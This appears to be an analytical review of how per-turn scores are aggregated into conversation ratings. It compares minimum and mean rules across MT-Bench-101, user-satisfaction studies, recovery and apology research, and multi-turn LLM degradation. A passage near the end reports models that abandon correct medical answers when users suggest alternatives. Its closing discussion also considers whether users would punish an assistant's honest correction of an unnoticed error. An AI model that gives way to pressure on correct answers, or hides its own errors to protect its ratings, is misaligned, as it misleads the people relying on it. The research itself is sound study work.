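Another problem is that the experts rated only whole dialogues, so all the turn scores came from GPT-4. If GPT-4 scores turns higher than the experts would, the minimum can match the experts' ratings even when they are averaging. Suppose the experts think three replies deserve 7, 8 and 9, and average them to get 8. If GPT-4 scores each reply one point higher, the mean is 9 and the minimum is 8, the same as the experts' rating.

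Language models do differ this much in how generously they score. When Bai and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Qwen-72B-Chat as the judge, the top five models stayed in the same order, but the average score of Mixtral-8x7B rose from 7.38 to 8.32. Changing the judge could therefore change agreement on exact scores even if people kept judging the same way.

Other measures would compare the two rules more fairly. *CultureConverse* (2026), which simulates conversations in East and Southeast Asian settings, reports how often two scores fall within one point of each other, how far apart they are on average, and whether the language model is stricter than the human raters. With these three figures for both the minimum and the mean, we could see whether the minimum predicts the experts' ratings better or only matches them exactly more often.

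### Agreement beyond chance

Raters who give nearly every dialogue a 9 will agree most of the time without much skill. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Bai and colleagues report a kappa of 0.672 among the experts. Between GPT-4 and the experts it was 0.676 over all the ratings, 0.681 on average with each expert, and 0.699 with the majority vote. They report none for the mean rule, so the evidence that the minimum beats the mean rests entirely on the uncorrected percentages.

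Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. *Rating Roulette* (2025) re-examined human votes on MT-Bench, the older benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. Raw agreement was 0.827, but Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was only 0.478.

In Bai and colleagues' study, the correction nearly removes GPT-4's apparent advantage over the experts, which is seven percentage points in raw agreement but at most 0.027 in kappa. Part of the apparent advantage may come from comparing GPT-4 with a majority vote, which is less erratic than a single expert's vote. In Zheng and colleagues' study, two human experts agreed on 81% of first-turn votes, excluding ties, while an expert and the majority agreed on 90%. So the 87% agreement doesn't show that GPT-4 with the minimum rule judges dialogues better than an expert does.

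The figures also suggest that the experts' ratings clustered on a few scores. If the 80% agreement and the kappa of 0.672 describe the same ratings, chance agreement must have been about 39%. It would have been only 10% if the experts had used all ten scores equally often.

Agreement of 80% on a ten-point scale is high. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025), five annotators also rated whole dialogues. All five gave the same rating for 45% of the dialogues, four agreed on 25% and three on 30%, so any two annotators agreed about 70% of the time. Five raters who labelled single turns for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had an average kappa of only 0.33. Bai and colleagues' experts may have agreed more because they answered a narrower question.

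### What the experts judged

Bai and colleagues asked the experts to rate overall quality by whether the replies met the requirements of the task. This encourages conjunctive judgement, in which every part has to be good enough. An expert checking whether an assistant can follow a change of topic has good reason to fail the dialogue about *Inception*, but the user might ask again with the film's title, get an answer and leave satisfied.

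The experts rated conversations they had only read, and people who rate their own conversations may weigh the turns differently. It's also hard to know what "overall quality" means for these dialogues, because each user message follows from a golden reply and not from what the model wrote. If the model asks about the user's budget and the golden reply asks about dates, the user's next message will be about dates.

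Bai and colleagues compared the minimum only with the mean, so the last-turn and peak-end rules might have matched the experts just as well. When the last reply scores lowest, the last-turn rule gives the same score as the minimum, and so does the peak-end rule if it counts the worst turn as the peak. This probably happened often, because in seven of the 13 tasks the models' average scores were lower in later turns than in the first.

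### A later test with a different result

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on dialogues in 2025 or 2026, although *UniDial-EvalKit* now uses the lowest turn score by default. A repeat would need dialogues of more uneven quality than current models produce on MT-Bench-101, where the models tested with that toolkit score between 85% and 94%.

The closest later test, *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026), used four benchmarks in which people had labelled whole document summaries as faithful or unfaithful to the source. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, so the human labels should follow the minimum sentence label. Zhang and colleagues had five language models check every sentence, then correlated the human labels with the minimum and the mean of the models' sentence labels.

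On two of the benchmarks, the mean correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did for all five models, but on the other two this held for only three of the five. On the largest benchmark, which has 20,000 summaries, the most accurate model's labels gave a correlation of 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. Correlation doesn't penalise a score for being fractional, so this comparison avoids the scale problem in Bai and colleagues' study.

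A judge's mistakes distort the minimum more than the mean. If a model wrongly flags one sentence in a faithful four-sentence summary, the minimum drops from 1 to 0 but the mean drops only to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues checked 492 sentences by hand to see whether such mistakes could explain the result, and found that the models' error rates were too low. This slightly strengthens Bai and colleagues' finding too, because random mistakes by GPT-4 should have distorted the minimum more, yet the minimum still agreed with the experts more often than the mean did.

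People may have approved faulty summaries because they overlooked the faults. In the largest benchmark, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 14% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. A reviewer checked 27 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 24 were unsupported. A rater who intends to reject any summary with an error will still approve one if they miss the error, and their labels will look as if they had averaged the quality of the sentences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that checking a long text sentence by sentence is tiring, so people fall back on a general impression.

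Bai and colleagues' experts had only about three turns to read and one skill to check, so they probably missed fewer failures. The two results are compatible if people rate a dialogue roughly by the worst failure they notice. The minimum would then predict ratings best for short dialogues with obvious errors, and the mean would do better when dialogues are long or the errors are hard to spot.

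## When users rate both turns and whole conversations, which turns count most?

In the MT-Bench-101 study, people rated only whole dialogues. In several other studies, people also scored individual replies, and in some of these the people rating the conversation had taken part in it. The results of these studies differ on whether early or late turns count for more. Most show little sign that the worst turn dominates the conversation rating, but none reports how well the lowest turn score alone predicts that rating. The studies with both kinds of rating are from 2019 to 2022 and are outdated as evidence about assistants, because they used systems much weaker than today's or had people play the assistant.

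### Early turns or late turns

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) collected ratings of both turns and whole conversations from the users themselves. For 45 days, 51 university students and staff brought their own questions to a chat service. Another 25 people pretended to be the AI system and looked up the answers with search engines. This produced 1,131 conversations in Chinese, with about three replies each. After each conversation, the user rated every turn in order, from 0 to 4, and then rated the whole conversation. Nine outside annotators, working in groups of three, did the same from transcripts.

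To find out which turns mattered, Chu and colleagues predicted the user's dialogue rating with a weighted sum of the turn scores. The weight of turn $t$ was

$$w_t = \lambda\,\frac{e^{a(\theta_t - c)^2}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T} e^{a(\theta_u - c)^2}} + \frac{1-\lambda}{T}.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is one feature of the turn, such as its position, its rating or the length of the reply. Depending on $a$ and $c$, the weight can rise or fall with that feature, or it can peak or dip somewhere in the middle. The setting $\lambda$ controls how far the weights depart from equality, and at $\lambda = 0$ the formula becomes the mean rule. (The published version omits the exponential in the denominator. This must be a misprint, because the weights wouldn't add up to 1 without it.)

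They tested the predictions on pairs of conversations by the same user, one that had satisfied the user (a rating of 3 or 4) and one that had not. Position was the most useful feature, and the predictions were best when early turns had more weight, but the gain over the plain mean was small. With the annotators' turn scores, the plain mean picked the more satisfying conversation 66.5% of the time, and weighting by position raised this to 68.0%. With the users' own turn scores, weighting by position raised it from 86.6% to 87.8%.

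Other researchers found that late turns count for more. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers each chatted with one of four chatbots related to BlenderBot, an early open-domain system. They marked every reply as it arrived and rated the conversation from 1 to 5 after the sixth. Smith and colleagues regressed the final rating on the six turn scores, with about 68 conversations per chatbot. Later turns tended to get larger coefficients, and Smith and colleagues suggested that workers may have remembered recent turns best. Ghazarian and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a spoken assistant.

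In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) had 32 crowdworkers read 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Five workers rated each conversation, scoring three selected replies first and then the whole conversation. A successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall rating more than the turns before it.

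In these studies, a turn's position may matter because it tracks how important the turn is. Smith and colleagues' workers always opened with "Hi!", so the first replies were mostly greetings, which gave them little to like or dislike. Someone who asks for a film recommendation often gets what they came for near the end, when they accept a suggestion. But a person who brings a question to a search service may get the main answer in the first reply and then ask about details. Chu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but memory doesn't explain their result well, because their users had just gone through the turns in order and should have remembered the last ones best.

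Position weights also don't show whether people judge a conversation by its worst turn. Suppose each of six replies has an independent 80% chance of being good, and a user approves of the conversation only if all six are good. A linear regression of approval on the quality of each reply would give every turn the same coefficient, $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. If the user instead reported the share of good replies, every turn would get $1/6 \approx 0.17$. The weights are equal across turns in both cases, so their pattern can't distinguish judging by the worst reply from averaging.

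Weakest-link judgement can look like a recency effect. If reply $t$ is good with probability $p_t$, and all the replies are good with probability $P$, the strict user's coefficient for turn $t$ is $P/p_t$. When the first three replies are each good 90% of the time and the last three 60%, the coefficients are about 0.17 for the early turns and 0.26 for the late ones. The late turns seem to matter more only because they fail more often. This probably doesn't explain Smith and colleagues' result, since the largest BlenderBot's scores stayed fairly level after the first two turns. But it could easily happen with an assistant that gets worse in long conversations.

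### Do bad turns count for more?

Chu and colleagues also let the weights depend on each turn's own rating. The predictions improved when highly rated turns got more weight. If users judged by the weakest link, the predictions should have improved when poorly rated turns got more weight.

They explain this by arguing that the annotators' low ratings were less credible, because dissatisfaction depends on personal and emotional factors. If so, the result is weaker evidence about users than it seems. An annotator may give a 1 to a reply the user was happy with. Putting extra weight on that 1 would make the prediction worse, even if users react very strongly to replies they themselves dislike.

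A second result is harder to attribute to the annotators. Chu and colleagues searched for the best way to rescale the turn scores before averaging them, and the best scale they found replaced 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 1, 4, 4, 20 and 60. On this scale, a conversation rated 4, 4 and 0 averages about 40, while one rated 3, 3 and 3 averages 20. The plain mean and the minimum both rank the second higher. The rescaled scores therefore reward excellent replies and barely distinguish a bad reply from a terrible one. Averaging the rescaled scores also beat the plain mean when the users' own turn scores were used, but by only 0.6 percentage points, and picking the best of many scales tends to produce a small advantage anyway.

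(Chu and colleagues' results also include an option called "min". It takes the lowest of several annotators' ratings of one turn, or the lowest of a user's ratings of several replies in a row. It doesn't test the minimum rule.)

*Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (2021) offers a similar hint. It compares automatic scores with people's satisfaction in conversations about Wikipedia topics. Of the scores for whole conversations, the one based on the single most relevant answer did best, but even that was a poor guide, agreeing with satisfaction less than 60% of the time.

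Siro and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against a strict minimum, in which users judge a conversation only by its worst reply. The conversation was satisfactory overall in 96% of cases when a reply was relevant, and in 43% when it was not. Users who judged by a strict minimum would hardly ever be satisfied with a conversation containing an irrelevant reply.

But the fall from 96% to 43% is also large. "Satisfactory" meant that most of the five workers gave the conversation at least 3 out of 5, so a bad reply could have lowered a rating from 5 to 3 without changing the figures. The sample was also small, at 120 replies from 40 conversations. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) notes that neighbouring turns in a conversation are not independent, so pooling them can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Siro and colleagues' figures are compatible with people giving bad replies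 a lot of extra weight, as long as good replies still count.

Some faults appear only across several turns. One of the workers liked the recommender's suggestions but complained that it kept repeating itself. If each reply scored well on its own, as it might have, neither the mean nor the minimum of the turn ratings would reveal the problem. Ratings of the individual replies for relevance and interest explained 58% of the variation in overall ratings. Adding the workers' judgements of the whole conversation, such as whether the recommender had understood the request, raised this to 84%.

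### The Alexa models

*Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues at Amazon, 2020) makes the most explicit case that bad turns should weigh more. It uses 3,129 conversations with Alexa about things like music, weather and restaurant bookings. Experts rated all 20,167 turns from 1 to 5, and the users rated the whole conversations.

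One of their examples shows the problem with averaging turn ratings. A user asks for a cab, and the assistant earns a 5 for each of the first two turns. The user then says to cancel the ride, but the assistant confirms the booking and charges $50. That turn gets a 1, and so does the whole dialogue, although the mean turn rating is 3.7. The example fits weakest-link judgement and the last-turn rule equally well, because the worst turn is also the last.

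Bodigutla and colleagues trained a neural network that could learn how much weight to give each turn. They print the weights for a twelve-turn conversation about a film, in which the assistant played the wrong soundtrack and couldn't find a showing. The worse turns got more weight, but the weights ranged only from 0.073 to 0.090. They lower the average of the network's turn scores from 2.65 to 2.54, which is still well above the lowest score of 1.1. A soft minimum would need a temperature of about 20 to produce weights this even, and at that temperature it is practically the mean on a five-point scale.

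This is one conversation, and the network also used a summary of the whole conversation, so a turn could influence the prediction through that summary as well as through its weight. The overall results don't settle which turns count most either. The network's predictions correlated at 0.70 with users' ratings, compared with 0.63 for an older model that used the average turn score and 0.66 for a simpler network that didn't weight the turns. The 0.70 and 0.63 figures were each uncertain by about 0.06.

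The older model is from *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019). It classified users as satisfied or dissatisfied, using 1,042 dialogue ratings from ten users. Adding the average of its predicted turn scores raised its accuracy from 68% to 79%, and that average became its most useful input. We don't know whether the lowest score would have done as well, because the comparison didn't include it.

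Users also vary in how forgiving they are. In one example from the 2020 paper, the assistant fails to book a table at either of two restaurants and then stops responding. The user still gave the conversation 4 out of 5, while the network predicted 2.3.

### Users and outside readers

An outside reader may not know which turn the user found worst. In Chu and colleagues' data, the annotators' original dialogue rating matched the user's exactly in only 33% of conversations, or 62% if ratings of 3 and 4 count as the same grade. Agreement was slightly higher on single turns, at 39% and 68%.

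Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations where the two ratings were at least two grades apart. When the user was less satisfied, the most common complaint was that a reply was too short to be useful. Other users found replies too long, too slow or aggressive in tone. Someone reading the finished transcript doesn't have to wait for replies, and may not care whether they are long enough for the user's purpose.

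The annotators also discussed their disagreements. When one of the three disagreed with the other two, the group was more likely to adopt that person's view if their rating was lower than if it was higher. Chu and colleagues suggest that a low rating often comes from noticing a specific problem. This would fit the idea that readers judge a dialogue by the worst failure they notice, since once one reader points out a fault, the others can see it too.

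Ghazarian and colleagues' main sample was 687 conversations between real users and a spoken assistant, averaging 11.7 turns. Annotators marked whether each reply had a problem. These marks did not track the users' ratings of the whole conversations, possibly because users forgot parts of what they heard.

Forgetting can't have made the users' ratings meaningless, though. Ghazarian and colleagues also built a model that scores each turn and averages the scores, with or without extra weight for some positions. At its best, it correlated at 0.36 with the users' dialogue ratings and at only 0.27 with the annotators'. They trained versions of it on the annotators' marks, on the mood of the user's next message, and on whether the user stopped after that turn. They don't report which version did best, but the last two use the user's behaviour, which may reveal reactions that annotators miss.

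Chu and colleagues also modelled when users stop, assuming that a user continues a conversation only while still patient and not yet satisfied. Using the annotators' turn scores, the model picked the more satisfying conversation 70.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the plain mean. The last turn is ambiguous in this model because a user may leave either satisfied or out of patience.

### Ratings of current assistants

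The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* has much newer ratings from the people who held the conversations. In China, 115 participants used a language-model assistant to plan meals, gifts, trips and courses of study. They held 1,833 conversations and rated 8,060 replies from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.23, and 84% of the replies got a 4 or a 5, the ratings that count as satisfied in the benchmark.

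People differ in what they find satisfying, so the benchmark's judge infers each user's thresholds from their ratings on other tasks. In a test with 20 users, a small open model's scores correlated with the users' ratings at 0.14 without this history and at 0.30 with it. A judge without this history will often pick the wrong reply as the worst, which should hurt the minimum rule more than the mean rule.

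The participants also answered questions about each conversation's detail and variety, but the benchmark doesn't describe an overall dialogue rating, so we can't use it to compare aggregation rules. It does show how much the choice of rule could matter. About 16% of replies left the user unsatisfied, and a conversation had 4.4 replies on average. If the bad replies were spread at random, roughly half of all conversations would contain at least one. Users who judged by the worst reply would be unhappy with about half of their conversations, even though they were satisfied with 84% of the replies. The true share is probably lower, since bad replies tend to cluster. One extra question at the end of each conversation, asking for an overall rating, would show how many of these users were actually dissatisfied.

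*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored single turns for safety, the average of its scores closely tracked the scores for full conversations. This is useful for auditing chatbots cheaply, but it isn't evidence about how users judge a conversation.

### Why the studies disagree

The older studies differ in nearly every respect that could affect the answer.

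| Study | Conversations | Who scored the turns | Who rated the dialogue | Turns that counted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 1,131, search | Users and annotators | Users and annotators | Early, highly rated |
| Smith and colleagues | About 270, casual chat | Users | Users | Late |
| Siro and colleagues | 40, film advice | Readers | Readers | Final |
| Ghazarian and colleagues | 774, spoken | Annotators | Users and annotators | Late |
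| Bodigutla and colleagues (2020) | 3,129, spoken tasks | Experts | Users | Poorly rated, slightly |

Ordinary users don't score each reply before judging a conversation, and having to do so may change their judgement. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that rating every turn just before the whole conversation encourages users to base the overall rating on the turn ratings. Someone who has just entered 4, 4 and 1 may feel obliged to give something in between, even if they would otherwise have called the conversation a failure. Smith and colleagues also collected both ratings on one screen and had the same concern. Siro and colleagues put the dialogue rating on a separate page and didn't let workers go back, which should reduce the problem but not remove it.

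Turn scores can also drift over a conversation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), people's ratings of single replies rose on average as the dialogues went on, although replies written by language models did worse over time relative to those written by humans. If raters become more generous as a conversation continues, the lowest score will tend to come early for reasons that have little to do with the reply.

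Conversation length can also bias tests of the minimum rule. Satisfied users in Chu and colleagues' study had longer conversations than dissatisfied ones, averaging 3.15 replies against 2.62, perhaps because good answers encouraged them to ask more. The satisfying conversations would therefore have had slightly lower minimums by chance, making the rule look worse. In the web-search sessions, length made the rule look better. A fair test would compare conversations of equal length.

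The minimum and the mean of a conversation's turn scores are hard to tell apart as predictors of its overall rating, because they usually rise and fall together. If the scores in a five-turn conversation are independent and follow a bell curve, the two correlate at about 0.67. Real turn scores aren't independent, since some conversations go well throughout and others go badly. If half of the variation in turn scores comes from such differences between conversations, the correlation rises to about 0.91.

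If users judge a conversation by the average of its turns, and the mean turn rating correlates at 0.60 with their dialogue ratings, the minimum would still correlate at about 0.55. If they judge by the worst turn, the two figures swap. A study would need roughly 300 conversations to have a good chance of detecting this difference, and Siro and colleagues had 40. Findings that average turn scores predict satisfaction well, such as those of the 2019 Alexa study, therefore show that turn scores matter, but weakest-link judgement would have produced nearly the same result.

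Chu and colleagues' public dataset contains users' own ratings of both individual turns and whole conversations. It is large enough for anyone to compare conversations with the same number of turns and the same mean turn rating, and check whether those with a lower minimum turn rating got lower overall ratings.

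## Does a good recovery cancel a bad response?

A good recovery probably repairs part of the damage from a bad reply, and occasionally all of it, but it can't raise a conversation's score if that score is strictly the minimum across replies. Suppose an assistant misunderstands the second of four requests and then fixes its mistake, so that its replies score 8, 2, 8 and 9. The minimum is 2, the same as if the assistant had never fixed the mistake and scored 8, 2, 3 and 2. In at least one benchmark, later apologies likewise don't raise the score. An assistant trained on the minimum would gain no reward by recovering.

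If people judge a conversation by its worst reply, they should rate the repaired conversation no higher than the unrepaired one, whereas if they average the replies, they should rate it much higher (6.75 against 3.75). Either way, the repaired conversation should still score lower than a flawless one with four replies worth 8. If people like the repaired conversation as much as the flawless one, neither the minimum nor the mean describes their judgement.

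### Poor starts and stable conversations

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, looked for signs of recovery in about 2,100 conversations between crowdworkers and an AI assistant. The conversations averaged 8.7 turns, and participants rated their satisfaction with each conversation from 1 to 5 but did not rate individual replies. Instead, Gooding and Grefenstette turned every message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together, and measured the distances between embeddings. The distance from the user's first message to the first reply indicates how relevant that reply was. The average distance between consecutive turns, which they call volatility, indicates how much the conversation jumped around.

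These signals help predict satisfaction. Given two conversations with different ratings, a model that used only the distances and the timing of the messages picked the higher-rated one 68% of the time. A language model that read the full transcript was right 70% of the time, and a combination of the two was right 80% of the time.

Gooding and Grefenstette then fitted regressions to see how pairs of signals jointly predicted satisfaction, allowing for curved relationships and for differences between users. Predicted satisfaction was highest when a stable conversation followed a distant first reply, and lowest when a volatile conversation followed a close one. The strongest combined effect was a sharp drop in satisfaction when users kept to a consistent line of questions but the replies drifted further and further from what they asked.

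Gooding and Grefenstette interpret the peak as a reward for recovering from an early error. If they're right, weakest-link judgement is wrong, but the evidence for their interpretation is weak. A "poor start" here only means one that is far from the user's message. A useful clarifying question can be far from that message, and a wrong answer can be close to it. By the study's definitions, users were also more satisfied when replies were further from their stated goal, so distance is an unreliable sign of poor quality.

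The direction of cause and effect is unclear too, because the user's messages count towards volatility. In one example conversation, the assistant repeatedly fails to identify a television episode, so the user gives up and changes the subject by showing it a bottle of tea tree oil. Adjusting for differences between users doesn't solve this, since the same user can have good and bad conversations.

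The size of the effects is another reason for caution. The study names 26 signals with a significant effect on satisfaction. These would make 325 pairs, from which Gooding and Grefenstette dropped the highly correlated ones and selected the four with the largest combined effects. The largest effect was 12.03, although two ratings on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4. If the effect is in rating points, the regression must be extrapolating to combinations of signals that few or no conversations had, and the peak for recovery could be among them. An experiment that randomly gave some users a bad first reply, then repaired it for half of them, would be much more informative.

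The study also measured the distance of the least relevant reply from its prompt, which resembles the minimum rule. Users were less satisfied when this distance or the average distance was larger, and the evidence was somewhat stronger for the least relevant reply (p = 0.003, against 0.035 for the average). In casual conversations, though, the distance of the *most* relevant reply was one of the clearest predictors of satisfaction, and Gooding and Grefenstette suggest that a single excellent reply can improve a rambling chat.

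### Apologies and corrections

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which a social chatbot called Drew made an error, and either Drew, a webpage or an expert chatbot corrected it. All the corrections changed people's beliefs equally well, but only Drew's own correction left its credibility intact. Some participants said they had come to see the error as an honest mistake based on incomplete information. Others trusted Drew less than before the error, even after it corrected itself.

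What a chatbot does after an error therefore affects how people see it, though sometimes it only partly restores their trust. Trust in a chatbot isn't the same as a rating of the conversation, but the two are probably related.

When people reinterpret an error, they may also change the score they give that turn. A user might give a reply 2 out of 10 when it arrives but 5 after the assistant has explained and fixed the mistake. If the user scores the turns at the end, as in the study of conversational search by Chu and colleagues, the lowest score will be 5, and a higher dialogue rating would still be consistent with weakest-link judgement. To test whether later replies can compensate for a bad one, researchers need users to score each reply as it appears.

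The type of apology also matters. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and then apologised, and asked them to choose between two apologies. Participants generally preferred an apology that explained the error. But when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a girl who liked problem-solving, they preferred one that acknowledged her feelings, and when it had invented a citation, they had no clear preference. Every conversation contained an error, and every apology came with a successful fix, so the experiment can't measure how much of the damage an apology repairs.

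The answer may depend on which outcome researchers measure. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a survey by Lee and colleagues that compared ways for a robot to make up for a service error. Compensation improved satisfaction with the service the most, but an apology or a choice of options did more to make people willing to use the robot again.

### The service recovery paradox

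Some marketing researchers believe that a well-handled failure can leave customers more satisfied than no failure. They call this the service recovery paradox. One explanation is that customers compare the repair with what they expected. A guest who expects an argument about a lost hotel booking and gets a better room may leave happier than a guest whose booking was in order.

de Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, found 21 studies that tested the idea and combined their results. On average, there was a significant positive effect on satisfaction. There was no significant effect on customers' intention to buy again, on what they told other people, or on their image of the company.

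Even the null results fit poorly with weakest-link judgement, which predicts that customers who experienced a failure will give clearly lower ratings. However, the paradox concerns only excellent recoveries, which are rare. Few dissatisfied customers complain, and few who complain receive a satisfactory response. The effect on satisfaction also varied with the type of service, whether the participants were students, and whether researchers measured satisfaction once or over time.

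de Matos and colleagues expected the paradox to be weaker when the failure is serious, when the customer has experienced one before, when it seems likely to happen again, or when the company could have prevented it. Too few studies had measured these conditions for the meta-analysis to test them.

Several of these conditions often apply to AI assistants. In the conversation about the television episode, the assistant apologised twice in similar words and still didn't identify the episode. A user who sees this has good reason to expect more failures. A chatbot also gives up nothing of value when it apologises, unlike a hotel that upgrades a guest. The paradox may therefore be weaker for assistants than for hotels. Testing this directly would require comparing repaired conversations with flawless ones.

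### How one bad reply leads to others

So far we have assumed that the assistant recovers. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) found that language models often don't. The experiment used 600 instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, then revealed at most one piece per turn.

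In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the assistant has to work out how long he will take to have 60. If the user mentions the melting last, the assistant may already have answered "three hours". It then has to drop that answer and recalculate with a net gain of 12 an hour, which gives five hours.

Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. When the models received an instruction in pieces over several turns, they performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. The wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop, because models that received all the pieces in a single message kept about 95% of their performance with the whole instruction.

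Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi ran every instruction ten times and compared a model's 90th-percentile score (a good run) with its 10th-percentile score (a bad run). Good runs were only 16% worse in conversation than with the full instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer before they had enough information and then rely too heavily on those answers.

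Repeating the information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message and 59.1 when it received them over several turns. When the user restated everything at the end of the conversation, it scored 76.6. That final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation probably caused the remaining 14-point gap.

Newer models still lose performance in multi-turn conversations, but less than older ones did. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same method and found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, while the older GPT-4o lost 19.3.

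Li and colleagues also tested directly whether an earlier reply had caused the poor result. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than it did with the full instruction. In each, they replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same, and had the model rewrite the replies that followed. In 64% of the conversations, at least one such replacement improved the final result. On tasks graded pass or fail, 48% of the failures became successes.

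These percentages overstate the effect of any single reply, because each conversation had about six replies to try and a model may succeed on a second attempt by luck. For 40 conversations with a small model, Li and colleagues therefore compared the replacements with a plain rerun. The replacements still scored about 8 points higher on average, so the earlier replies had done harm. In two thirds of the conversations that improved, replacing any one of several replies helped, which suggests that the trouble often didn't come from a single bad reply.

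In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o look for the causes of failed conversations and traced 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies. They also tested models on maths problems in which the user first gives false information and then corrects it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, solved 67% of these problems. It solved 82% after they trained it to answer as it would if it had received the correct information all at once, and 84% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same conversations, so models can learn to recover in more than one way.

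A model that gives in to every objection hasn't learned to recover, though. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, gave 17 models medical questions and then suggested other answers one at a time. Models that had correctly replied "none of the above" often switched to a new suggestion, about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. On difficult cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 2.3 points when it had to defend a correct answer and by 29.5 points when it had to defend "none of the above".

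Falling scores don't always mean that errors are spreading. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, but the follow-up questions may have been harder. Errors spread less when a task divides into separate parts. Laban and Hayashi found no loss when the user asked for a translation two sentences at a time, since a mistake in one sentence doesn't require the model to rewrite the next.

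When an error spreads to later replies, averaging can look like weakest-link judgement. Suppose an assistant makes a mistake in its second reply and builds on it, so that its five replies score 8, 2, 3, 3 and 3. A user who rates the conversation 4 out of 10 is close to the mean of 3.8, though it might look as if they let one terrible reply outweigh everything else. If the mistake hadn't affected the later replies and the scores had been 8, 2, 8, 8 and 8, the mean would have been 6.8.

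This can't explain the expert ratings of MT-Bench-101, where a prepared reply replaced each failure before the next message. It could affect most studies of natural conversations. To rule it out, researchers would have to insert a bad reply and keep the quality of later replies fixed.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

Many mistakes do the user little harm if the assistant fixes them promptly. If a user asks about Java, the island, and gets an answer about the programming language, one more message usually solves the problem. The experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues included only mistakes that the user could plausibly notice and the chatbot could fix, and recovery is most likely to work for mistakes of this kind.

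Other mistakes do lasting harm. If someone has taken the wrong dose of a medicine on an assistant's advice, a correction may prevent a second dose but can't undo the first. De Matos and colleagues make the same point with a hotel guest who misses a flight because of a delay at the front desk. An apology might satisfy a guest who only had to wait, but it's unlikely to satisfy one who missed a flight.

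The same mistake can belong to either group, depending on when someone catches it. In one conversation in *Who's Sorry Now*, the user notices a wrong reservation time, and the chatbot apologizes and corrects it. If she had noticed only after arriving at the wrong hour, the same apology would have been worth much less. An annotator scoring the reply from the transcript would probably give it the same score in both cases.

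Programmers can often go back to the last version that worked. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six older models extend programs over eight turns. For 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, a later change broke something that had worked. A score based only on the newest request could leave out these failures. When they reran the earlier tests after every change, and returned to the last working version if one failed, DeepSeek-V3's final score rose from 75.8% to 87.9%. Returning to an earlier version would not help if the faulty program had already deleted a customer's only copy of a file.

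User ratings may also discourage some valuable corrections. An assistant that corrects a wrong tax deadline it gave earlier may save the user a fine, but if the user hadn't noticed the error, the correction also reveals a mistake that wouldn't otherwise have affected the rating. Whether users reward or punish this honesty matters for training. An experiment could test this by having an assistant admit to an unnoticed error in half of its conversations and stay silent in the rest.

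## How do benchmarks turn many turn scores into one?

Benchmark designers have to decide whether a good correction makes up for an earlier error, and they usually decide without asking users. Some score a conversation by its worst reply, while others average the scores of all the replies or use only the last one. Most give a reason for their choice, but few have checked whether another rule would match people's judgement better.

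### How much the rule matters

*UniDial-EvalKit* combines scores within each turn, then across the turns of each conversation, and finally across conversations. Researchers can instead average the turn scores from all conversations together, which gives longer conversations more weight.

The toolkit uses the lowest turn score as the conversation's score by default because its developers want one failed reply to count as a failed conversation. They don't say that users judge conversations this way, and they suggest other rules for researchers who care about average performance or the overall experience. They also warn that differences between published scores may come from the scoring rule rather than the models.

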